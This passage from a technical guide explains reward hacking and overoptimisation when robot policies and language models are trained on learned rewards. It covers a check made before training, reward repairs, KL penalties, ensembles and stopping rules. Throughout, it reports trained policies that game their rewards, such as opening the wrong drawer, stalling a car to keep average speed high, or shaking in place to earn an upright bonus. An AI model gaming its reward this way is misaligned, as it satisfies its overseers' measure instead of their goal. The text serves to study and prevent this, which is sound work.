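| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

After the five Robometer runs, the measured shares of success and wrong-drawer failure were about 27 and 25 per cent. The value of β here is only an illustration, so the close match means little. Luo and colleagues made a more careful prediction by reweighting the 512 initial rollouts individually and choosing β to match the rise in reward that training had produced. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some error is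 unavoidable because training also creates new behaviour, while reweighting can only redistribute behaviour that the initial policy already shows.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same rule for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They also give an exact version for any strength of optimisation. If g is 1 for rollouts with the unwanted behaviour and 0 for the rest, then

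change in share = covariance of g and exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β)

with both computed on the initial policy. Under strong optimisation, exp(r/β) is enormous for the few highest-scoring outputs, so these can decide the result even if the behaviour scores poorly on average. The weak-optimisation rule can then give the wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues got a similar result in further drawer experiments, where they kept the policy fixed and trained only a small selector to choose one of 24 noise patterns that the policy turns into actions. In one run under strong optimisation, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 and successes fell from 12 to 4.

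These smaller experiments also tested the formula across 26 settings on two tasks, where the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Each prediction used the rise in reward seen after training to set β, so this result supports the formula but doesn't show that it can forecast failures before training. The simpler comparison of mean rewards, which doesn't use that rise, correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The initial AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures correlated with that change at only 0.10. This is consistent with the rule being more useful than accuracy, but both correlations come from just five training runs.

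### Rollouts that compete with each other

The overall mean is the right comparison when a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout. This is not the case in Luo and colleagues' second task, where the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position and largely ignores its colour. If training makes it choose one position more often, it chooses the other less often, so stacks of one cube directly replace stacks of the other.

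Robometer happened to prefer stacks that used the cube in the second position. With a decoy of nearly the same red, its mean scores were:

| Starting position | Target cube | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.67 |

When the target is in the first position and the decoy in the second, Robometer scores stacks with the decoy higher than stacks with the target (0.67 against 0.55). The team predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase, and training on Robometer raised them from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on the true outcome eliminated them. When the cubes are swapped, stacks with the target score higher (0.73 against 0.52), and training on Robometer eliminated wrong-object stacks.

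The second prediction depends on what the decoy's 0.52 is compared with. An engineer who compared it with the overall mean in that arrangement, 0.34, would have incorrectly predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks. Luo and colleagues knew which comparison to use because they had swapped the cubes and seen that the policy kept choosing the same position. An engineer with a new task needs similar evidence of what the policy can and cannot distinguish.

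In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. The policy makes one choice of position for both colours, and Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low, so the reward favoured the target when the two colours were pooled. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would not increase. Training again removed these stacks, even with the near-red decoy that had caused the problem earlier.

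### The four-step check

The rule uses only rollouts of the initial policy, so the engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

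Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies. Two of these used a repaired version of Robometer, which scores re-rendered frames. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under the true reward:

| Study | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, competing rollouts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
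| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
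| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held. The team made seven of them before training, but already knew the results in the first and fourth rows. This is a good record, but the studies share only three initial policies and two tasks, so they are far from nine independent tests. The check is also of little use for predicting how large the effect of training will be. The gap in mean reward was larger in the first row than in the sixth, yet the wrong-object rate rose much more in the sixth.

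The check needs 120 to 512 rollouts, roughly 2 to 10 per cent of the 5,040 used in one training run. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically, and a person can label those from a physical robot by watching the videos. When Luo and colleagues scored the 120 hardware videos of the initial policy, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check reveals the same problem on real footage.

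When a reward combines a formula with a model, the engineer should check the total. Suppose the walking humanoid's initial policy shuffles in 20 of 400 rollouts. Those rollouts score 0.10 points per step below average on the formula but 0.15 above average on the learned arm-swing term. Their total is 0.05 above average, so training will tend to make shuffling more common. Halving the weight on the arm-swing term would put their total 0.025 below average.

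### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts that a failure will grow, the engineer has to change the reward, because making smaller changes to the policy only delays the failure. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the Robometer policies moved away from the initial policy.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues found a fix that requires no labels. After each rollout, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, move every object that the instruction does not name back to where it started, and render the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed, as it was at the start, and the middle drawer untouched, so nothing looks like progress.

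Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points. Training on true task completion had about the same effect. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the physical robot, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the ordinary ones.

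Two control experiments help explain why this works. When the frames were rendered a second time without moving the objects back, three stacking runs still ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. Training the drawer policy with a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, cut its successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the 88 initial successes, the robot had nudged another drawer.

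Re-rendering removes the reward for moving the wrong object, but it also hides damage to other objects, a problem that the drawer task does not reveal. A robot that knocks a glass off the table while opening the right drawer would still receive the full reward, because the new frames show the glass back in place. Where such damage matters, the reward needs a separate penalty for it.

If labels are available, the engineer can train a small classifier to recognise success and use its output as the reward. Luo and colleagues did this for the second initial policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked no better than the classifier alone. However, they trained the classifier on 384 labelled rollouts of that task, and avoiding such labels is a main reason for using a general reward model.

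### Failures that the check misses

The check works only for failures that someone has named. In the drawer task, the engineer has to think of the wrong drawer as a possible failure before labelling any rollouts. Otherwise, wrong-drawer rollouts are grouped with the other failures, and the group's average score still looks low. Watching the highest-scoring rollouts is an easy way to look for failures that nobody has named. In the study with the second initial policy, Robometer scored nearly 21,000 rollouts from the initial and trained policies, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring ones were wrong-drawer failures.

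A failure may also be too rare to appear in the sample. If the initial policy shuffles once in a thousand rollouts, a sample of 512 has a 60 per cent chance of containing no shuffle. Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests that a policy may never find such a behaviour in a short training run either, but might in a long one.

Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest sampling from a version of the policy that training on the current reward would produce, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. People label these samples, and the engineer corrects the reward before the real training begins. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad output that together make up 1 per cent of what the initial policy produces, and a label corrects the reward only for the kind it covers. By their formulas, even 7,000 labels on the initial policy's own outputs would very probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation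 to exploit, while about 1,500 labels on the reweighted samples would cover all 100 kinds with 95 per cent probability.

Their experiments are on language models that write clinical notes or flatter users, and a robot may be harder to sample this way. The method also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current one, which the engineer usually cannot verify. But the idea also applies to robots. Some of the rollouts that people judge should come from a policy already trained on the reward, even if the engineer plans to discard that policy.

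### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

An older check, which takes more resources, is to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward model. In the 2017 experiments, researchers refitted the reward model while the policy was learning from it. If the policy learned to exploit an error, people could notice it in the next round of comparisons, and the next version of the model could correct it. A good policy from this process therefore does not prove that the final reward model would produce another good policy from scratch.

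In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random starting parameters. They measured both policies with the true reward, which a program had also used to generate the preferences for training the reward model.

On the simulated cheetah, with the number of comparisons fixed at 2,000, training the first policy for longer, from 1 million up to 8 million steps, made that policy better but made the new policies trained on the learned rewards worse. Each setting had ten reward models and five new policies per model, so the pattern does not depend on one unlucky run.

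The comparisons probably explain this result. When the first policy trained for longer, nearly all the clips showed good running. The reward model learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but had few examples of clumsy movement to learn from. A new policy moves clumsily at first and needs useful rewards at that stage. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect in a simple grid world.

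Another experiment used a grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave high scores to squares in it. Some new policies went to those squares and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five reward networks, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, produced fewer extreme scores because the networks made different mistakes in the outer room. Every new policy then did at least as well as the first one, although averaging had made almost no difference to the first policy.

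These are small problems with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work at a larger scale. For a humanoid like the table-tennis player described earlier, even one full training run is expensive, and the engineer would want several because results vary between runs. Someone must then judge the new policies, because there is no true reward to measure them with.

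*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests a learned reward by checking whether it ranks a large, varied set of rollouts in the same order as the true reward. This avoids the compute needed to train policies on the learned reward. The paper argues that the check is also a stronger measure of alignment, because it covers every rollout and not only those ranked highest. That breadth is a weakness for an engineer about to train a policy. Training moves the policy towards the highest-ranked rollouts, so an error there matters more than an equally large error further down.

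Training a new policy from scratch is most informative when the engineer plans to reuse the reward, for instance with a different robot or training method. If the plan is only to improve an existing walk, this test is harsher than necessary. A randomly initialised humanoid has to learn from falls and flailing limbs, which the existing policy no longer produces, and a reward that is useless at that stage may still work well for small corrections to a competent walk. A short training run from the existing policy, followed by a look at what changed, tests those corrections more directly.

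## Training the policy and knowing when to stop

An engineer can check the initial policy's rollouts to predict whether training will make a known failure more common, but this check doesn't show how long to train. A policy can improve for hundreds of updates and then get worse while its reward keeps rising. The engineer therefore also needs ways to limit training and a measurement for deciding when to stop.

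### How the true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found human judgements too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold score is the true reward in this setup, they could measure the true reward at any time.

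They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, while the language model itself stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. For both, the team measured the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the initial policy's true reward set to zero, the results followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

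reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

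Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The true reward peaks 1.8 above its starting value, at a distance of d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. By a distance of 12.2, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy's score has probably risen throughout.

Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping too early also loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At c times the peak distance, the policy keeps c(1 − log c) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. It keeps 85 per cent at half the peak distance and 61 per cent at twice that distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so half the distance means about half the training. An engineer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early rather than late.

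One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest proxy score went to an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Single questions do not follow the curve closely, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

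Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Their paper reports no similar test of the reinforcement learning formula, which cannot be right at very small distances because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. That threshold does not apply to robots, since 700 comparisons per task were enough in the 2017 experiments.

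### What later work confirmed and changed

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length, which policies often exploit, did not prevent it either.

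Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, moving further brings no more true reward. By this rule, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons justifies a limit one-third higher and raises the achievable gain by about 15 per cent. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make longer training safe.

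Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain grew very slowly with M, as the theory predicts, although log M fitted the results almost as well as the square root of log M. They selected from or reweighted 8,192 answers per question and left policy training to future work. Their rule also doesn't specify the constant, so an engineer can use it to adjust a limit that already works but not to set the first one.

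Making a policy larger can also lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* varied the size of the policy's network far more, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and tested nine flawed reward formulas covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Larger networks led to lower true reward under five of the formulas, and under four the drop was abrupt.

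In one traffic simulation, the formula rewarded high average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Small networks steered a car onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. More precise control of the car's acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the training reward stayed about the same. The old stopping point for training may therefore no longer apply after an engineer enlarges a robot's network or gives it finer control.

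### The KL penalty

A robot policy often outputs a target for each joint and adds random noise with standard deviation s. If training moves the target by Δ and leaves the noise alone, the KL divergence for that joint at that step is

Δ²/(2s²)

With s at 0.1 radians and Δ at 0.01 radians, the KL divergence is 0.005 per joint per control step. For a humanoid with 29 joints that takes 500 control steps in a ten-second walk, the total is 72.5, although no joint target has moved by more than about half a degree. A limit of 20, the peak in the language model example, would rule out this change. KL limits therefore do not transfer between robots, or even between versions of one robot with different amounts of noise.

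The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a strong one can keep a policy from fixing its stiff arm swing. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty gave no more benefit than early stopping. A policy trained with it got more proxy reward at a given distance, but its true reward depended only on the distance. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested one family of language models.

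PPO, a widely used training algorithm that Gao and colleagues also used, keeps each update close to the previous version of the policy. Engineers can easily mistake this limit for the penalty, but many small updates can still take the policy a long way from where it started.

A stronger KL penalty slows the growth of a behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, but it does not remove that behaviour. For the earlier invented example, in which the reward model wrongly favours a shuffle, the formula for the trained policy gives these shares:

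| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|
| No training | 1% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |

No value of β brings the share below 1 per cent. Only a different reward can do that.

This limit is harder to apply to robot policies that generate actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action along a learned path, because computing their exact KL divergence takes a lot of computing power. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that training for such models often leaves the constraint out. Training can then push a policy towards outputs that the initial policy would never have generated, whereas an exact penalty only lets it change how often it produces outputs the initial policy could already generate. Han and colleagues tested this on toy data and images, and addressed it by tying training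 to examples that people preferred. They suspect the problem is more dangerous in robotics, which is plausible but remains an opinion.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking came up in connection with the drawer experiments, argue for measuring a policy's distance from the initial policy by the situations the robot ends up in. Their definition assumes only that the proxy reward correlates with the true one on the initial policy's behaviour, and the correlation may fail in situations the initial policy never reached. A penalty on individual actions is a poor measure of how far the robot has moved into such situations.

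Suppose a wheeled robot drives at half a metre a second along a platform and chooses its heading 50 times a second, with random noise of 5 degrees. If training shifts its heading 1 degree to the left, the KL divergence per step is only 1²/(2 × 5²) = 0.02, but after ten seconds the robot is nearly 9 centimetres off course, which may take it over the edge. If training instead makes it alternate between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right, the robot stays on course, but the divergence per step is 0.5. The action penalty is therefore 25 times as large for the harmless wobble as for the drift.

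Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence, the average of

(new frequency / old frequency − 1)²

over what the initial policy does. It grows with the square of the ratio, so it reacts strongly when the new policy spends much of its time where the initial policy rarely went. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and both gains are in standard deviations under the initial policy, then

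true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. The second part averages zero under the initial policy, and the chi-squared divergence limits how far training can shift that average. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.36, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.18. With a divergence of 1, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee that the true reward rose at all.

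In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in training a language model on human feedback, this penalty generally prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty on actions. None of these tests used a physical robot. The method also takes more computation, because the frequencies are unknown and another network has to estimate their ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. If that network's inputs leave out the coffee in the cup, it cannot detect that the robot has started spilling it.

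### Ensembles

An engineer can also train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. Each starts from different random parameters or sees a different sample of the comparisons, so they tend to agree on familiar behaviour and to differ on anything new. The reward is then the lowest of their scores, or the average minus some multiple of their standard deviation. Here are invented scores from five networks:

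| Gait | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stride | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Shuffle | 1.2, 0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 | 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.01 |

The plain average is slightly higher for the shuffle, but both cautious scores are clearly higher for the stride. Before computing these scores, the engineer has to shift each network's rewards to average zero on the same initial rollouts. Otherwise, the arbitrary constants in the networks' outputs would look like disagreement.

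Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization*, tested cautious scores of this kind on language models, using a setup modelled on Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often made the same mistakes.

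Shared mistakes are a serious concern for robots. Robometer and RoboReward come from different teams, yet both confused neighbouring drawers, so an ensemble of the two would have given a wrong score with high confidence. Lowering the reward for unfamiliar behaviour can also leave the policy with little reward for finding a better gait, since that gait may be unfamiliar too. An ensemble of five small networks that take logged states as input needs little compute, unlike one of five vision-language models with billions of parameters.

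Researchers may also have overestimated such remedies by testing them on data similar to the reward model's training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that leading methods against reward hacking in language models performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Training the reward model on scores for separate qualities as well as overall preferences helped.

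### Fresh judgements during training

The other limits keep the policy near behaviour that the reward model already scores accurately. New human judgements, which the 2017 experiments used throughout training, instead make the model more accurate on the policy's current behaviour.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games from demonstrations and comparisons, with the game score hidden from the agents. Each run used up to 6,800 comparisons, spread over the training, and most came from a program that used the score. The team then froze a reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch, without further comparisons.

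The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the frozen model had been trained on all the feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward but lowered the game score. When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but lasting exploitation occurred only with frozen models. This is good evidence for continuing feedback in Atari games, though the feedback came from an unusually reliable judge, a program with access to the true score.

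Human judges did clearly worse than the program in three games. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful, and some agents got stuck repeating those movements. New judgements correct the model's errors about what people prefer, but not people's own errors. For example, if viewers cannot see high torque in a video, their new judgements will not account for it either.

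Gao and colleagues estimated how much refitting could increase the true reward. If α and β stay the same after each refit and the distances add up, splitting a run of total distance d into k stages adds βd log k to the true reward. In the example that peaked at 1.8, refitting once halfway would raise the result to about 3.0. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and their assumptions cannot hold when k is very large, because the predicted reward grows without limit as k increases.

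At the pace of OpenAI's backflip comparisons, 6,800 judgements would take about seven and a half hours. Refitting also makes the training curve hard to read. The scale of a refitted model is arbitrary, so a rising reward may come from the change of model rather than an improvement in the policy. The engineer should keep each version of the model and score all saved policies with the same version.

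### What to record at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training. The engineer runs each checkpoint on the same starting positions and commands, and records the training reward, the verdict of a separate judge, and physical outcomes such as falls, foot sliding and contact with the wrong object.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of the first two measurements, again from language models. A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer should meet. During training, GPT-4o mini decided which criteria each answer met, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the team also gave the policy test questions from a different source and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model from another company and costs about 20 times as much to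 run.

On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues do not treat the size of the gap as evidence. A judge that always scores 20 points higher would create a gap even if training went well, but it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The direction of the curves is therefore more informative than the distance between them. A separate judge can still make errors that change with the policy's behaviour, and physical measurements help with this in robotics. For example, a simulator records which drawer moved, regardless of how either judge scores the video.

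Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on satisfying the same few every time. Leaving out about half reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points and raised the final score from 46 to about 53. The peak scores were similar, at 69.8 with dropout and 67.5 without. Keeping the best checkpoint from the ordinary run, at around step 200, would have prevented much more of the loss than dropout did, but finding that checkpoint requires the expensive judge. Each setting had only one run.

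Random omission would suit a robot reward model that scores several named qualities, such as smoothness and speed. It would be a poor idea for penalties on joint limits, which should apply at every step.

### A stopping rule

Returning to the humanoid with the stiff arm swing, suppose the engineer saves a checkpoint every 500 updates and shows viewers 200 pairs of walks from each, with the initial policy's walk as the other half of every pair. The numbers are invented:

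| Updates | Training reward per step | Viewers prefer the new walk | Foot slide per stride | Peak force at touch-down, in body weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | n/a | 3.1 cm | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4.71 | 58% | 2.4 cm | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.78 | 68% | 2.0 cm | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 4.83 | 70% | 1.9 cm | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 4.87 | 66% | 1.9 cm | 2.1 |
| 2,500 | 4.90 | 57% | 1.8 cm | 2.5 |

The training reward and the foot slide, which the reward penalises, both suggest that training should continue. But viewers liked the walk best at 1,500 updates, and the robot has started to stamp. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points on each percentage and nearly 5 on the difference between two. The drop from 70 to 66 per cent could easily be chance, but the drop to 57 probably is not.

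A workable rule is to stop once the viewers' preference has fallen more than two standard errors below its best value, or once a physical failure has clearly increased, even if the training reward is still rising. Here the viewers' preference alone would end the run at 2,500 updates, and the touch-down force would probably end it at 2,000. The engineer then goes back to the earliest checkpoint that does about as well as the best one, here the one at 1,000 updates. Its 68 per cent is indistinguishable from the best value of 70, and it lands more softly. The engineer should choose the rule before training, because it is tempting to explain away a fall in one measurement when the others look good.

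The chosen checkpoint needs another test on fresh rollouts. Even if all five trained checkpoints were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about 4 points too high on average, because the engineer picked it for its score. The engineer also used the touch-down force to choose the policy, so it is no longer an independent metric. At least one other measurement should stay out of the decision.

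This rule works when the policy first gets better and later gets worse. If failures increase along with successes, as they did in the drawer experiments, no checkpoint has the successes without the failures, and the engineer has to repair the reward and train again.

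## Measuring the trained policy independently of its reward

After 1,000 updates, the humanoid's feet slide less and viewers prefer its walk to the initial one. But the reward penalised sliding, and the engineer used the viewers' preference to choose this checkpoint. A fairer test would use a measurement that played no part in training the policy or choosing the checkpoint.

### Three conditions of independence

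A metric is independent of a training run if it meets three conditions:

1. It is not a term in the reward.
2. It does not come from the reward model.
3. The engineer did not use it repeatedly to pick the best policy.

Training a policy on a quantity usually improves that quantity, whether or not anything else improves. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and reported a large drop in joint acceleration. But their reward included penalties designed to lower joint acceleration, so the drop mainly shows that the penalties worked. The same problem can arise when a metric is closely related to a reward term. For example, penalising abrupt motor commands will probably reduce joint acceleration too, even if the reward has no acceleration term.

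*PhyMotion* (2026), a paper on generated videos of people, includes a case where a learned model, VideoAlign, was used both as the reward and to evaluate the result. After a video generator was trained on VideoAlign's motion-quality scores, the VideoAlign score for its videos rose by 25 per cent. Three physical scores, computed from a 3D reconstruction of each person, changed by no more than 2 per cent, and two of them fell. Using a different model to evaluate the result helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

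Fu and colleagues tried their method on Unitree's G1 humanoid with 38 combinations of training settings. The best combination lowered joint acceleration by 4.8 per cent, but the average reduction was only 1.7 per cent, and they report the improvement as non-significant. As with the checkpoints, part of the best combination's lead may be luck, because the best of 38 equally good combinations would score about 2.1 standard deviations above the average by chance.

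For the walking humanoid, these conditions rule out foot sliding, touch-down force (which the engineer used to help choose the checkpoint) and any score from the arm-swing model. Power use and the distance the robot keeps from people can still serve as independent metrics, provided the engineer did not look at them when choosing the checkpoint.

### What each metric reveals and misses

| Metric | How to compute it | Failure it reveals | What it misses |
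|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Final distance of the object from its goal, in metres | A robot that only appears to succeed | Harm to other objects, unless the engineer logs them too |
| Falls | Share of rollouts in which the torso drops or tilts past a limit | Loss of balance | Near-falls, and robots that stay up by doing nothing |
| Foot sliding | Horizontal speed of a foot in contact with the floor, in m/s | Skidding | Stamping |
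| Jerk | Rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³ | Shaking and abrupt movement | Smooth movement that is wrong or too small |
| Torque | Turning force at each joint, in newton-metres | Strain on motors and gears | Wasted movement under light load |
| Power | Torque × joint speed, summed over the joints, in watts | Gaits that waste energy | Motors that strain without moving |
| Contact force | Peak force at each contact, in newtons | Stamping and hard collisions | Gentle contact with the wrong object |
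| Clearance | Smallest distance from the robot to a person or object, in metres | Passing too close | How fast the robot was moving |

A robot can stay on its feet without doing its task. Fu and colleagues compared their method with three others, including Eureka, which has a language model write the reward. After 2.6 million training steps, the Eureka policies had the longest episodes, averaging 186 steps against 127 for a plain hand-written reward. But after 10 million training steps, the robot finished less than 3 millimetres from where it had started. The policies had learned to make it shake its legs on the spot and collect the reward for staying upright.

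The limits that define a fall depend on the robot. In *OMG*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates motions for the G1 from text, audio or human movement. When they filter their training data, they count a fall if the robot's base is below 0.20 metres, tilts more than 85 degrees, or is below 0.35 metres with a tilt over 60 degrees, for at least ten frames in a row. A robot that drops to one knee and recovers would probably not be counted as having fallen. Fu and colleagues at first used a height limit of 1.1 metres for the G1, copied from a taller simulated humanoid, but the G1 stands at 0.793 metres by the same measure. They used the limit in a reward, so the robot never received the bonus for standing. In a metric, the same limit would have counted every rollout as a fall.

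Different formulas for foot sliding can give very different results for the same slide. Suppose the humanoid walks for ten seconds with each foot on the floor 60 per cent of the time, and one foot slides once, at 0.25 metres a second for 0.2 seconds.

| Formula | Result for this walk |
|---|---|
| Average speed of feet in contact, as in *OMG* | 0.004 m/s |
| Square root of the average squared speed | 0.032 m/s |
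| Highest speed of a foot in contact | 0.25 m/s |
| *PhyMotion*'s sliding distance | 0 |

The slide barely shows in the average, but squaring the speeds before averaging gives brief, fast slides more weight. The zero comes from *PhyMotion*'s definition of contact, which counts a foot as touching the floor only if it is less than 2 centimetres above the floor and moving slower than 0.05 metres a second, so this foot counts as being in the air. An engineer with access to contact forces should use those to decide when a foot is on the floor.

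**Jerk.** With positions p recorded f times a second, Huang and colleagues estimate jerk at each tracked point of the body as

|p(t+3) − 3p(t+2) + 3p(t+1) − p(t)| × f³

and average the results. Low jerk and low sliding do not always go together. Among the seven text-to-motion models they tested, the motions from GENMO, an earlier generator, had the least foot sliding but three times the jerk of the smaller version of their own system. Falls can also make a policy look smooth. If a robot falls after two seconds of a ten-second test and then lies still, its average jerk is only about a fifth of what it was while walking, ignoring the impact itself.

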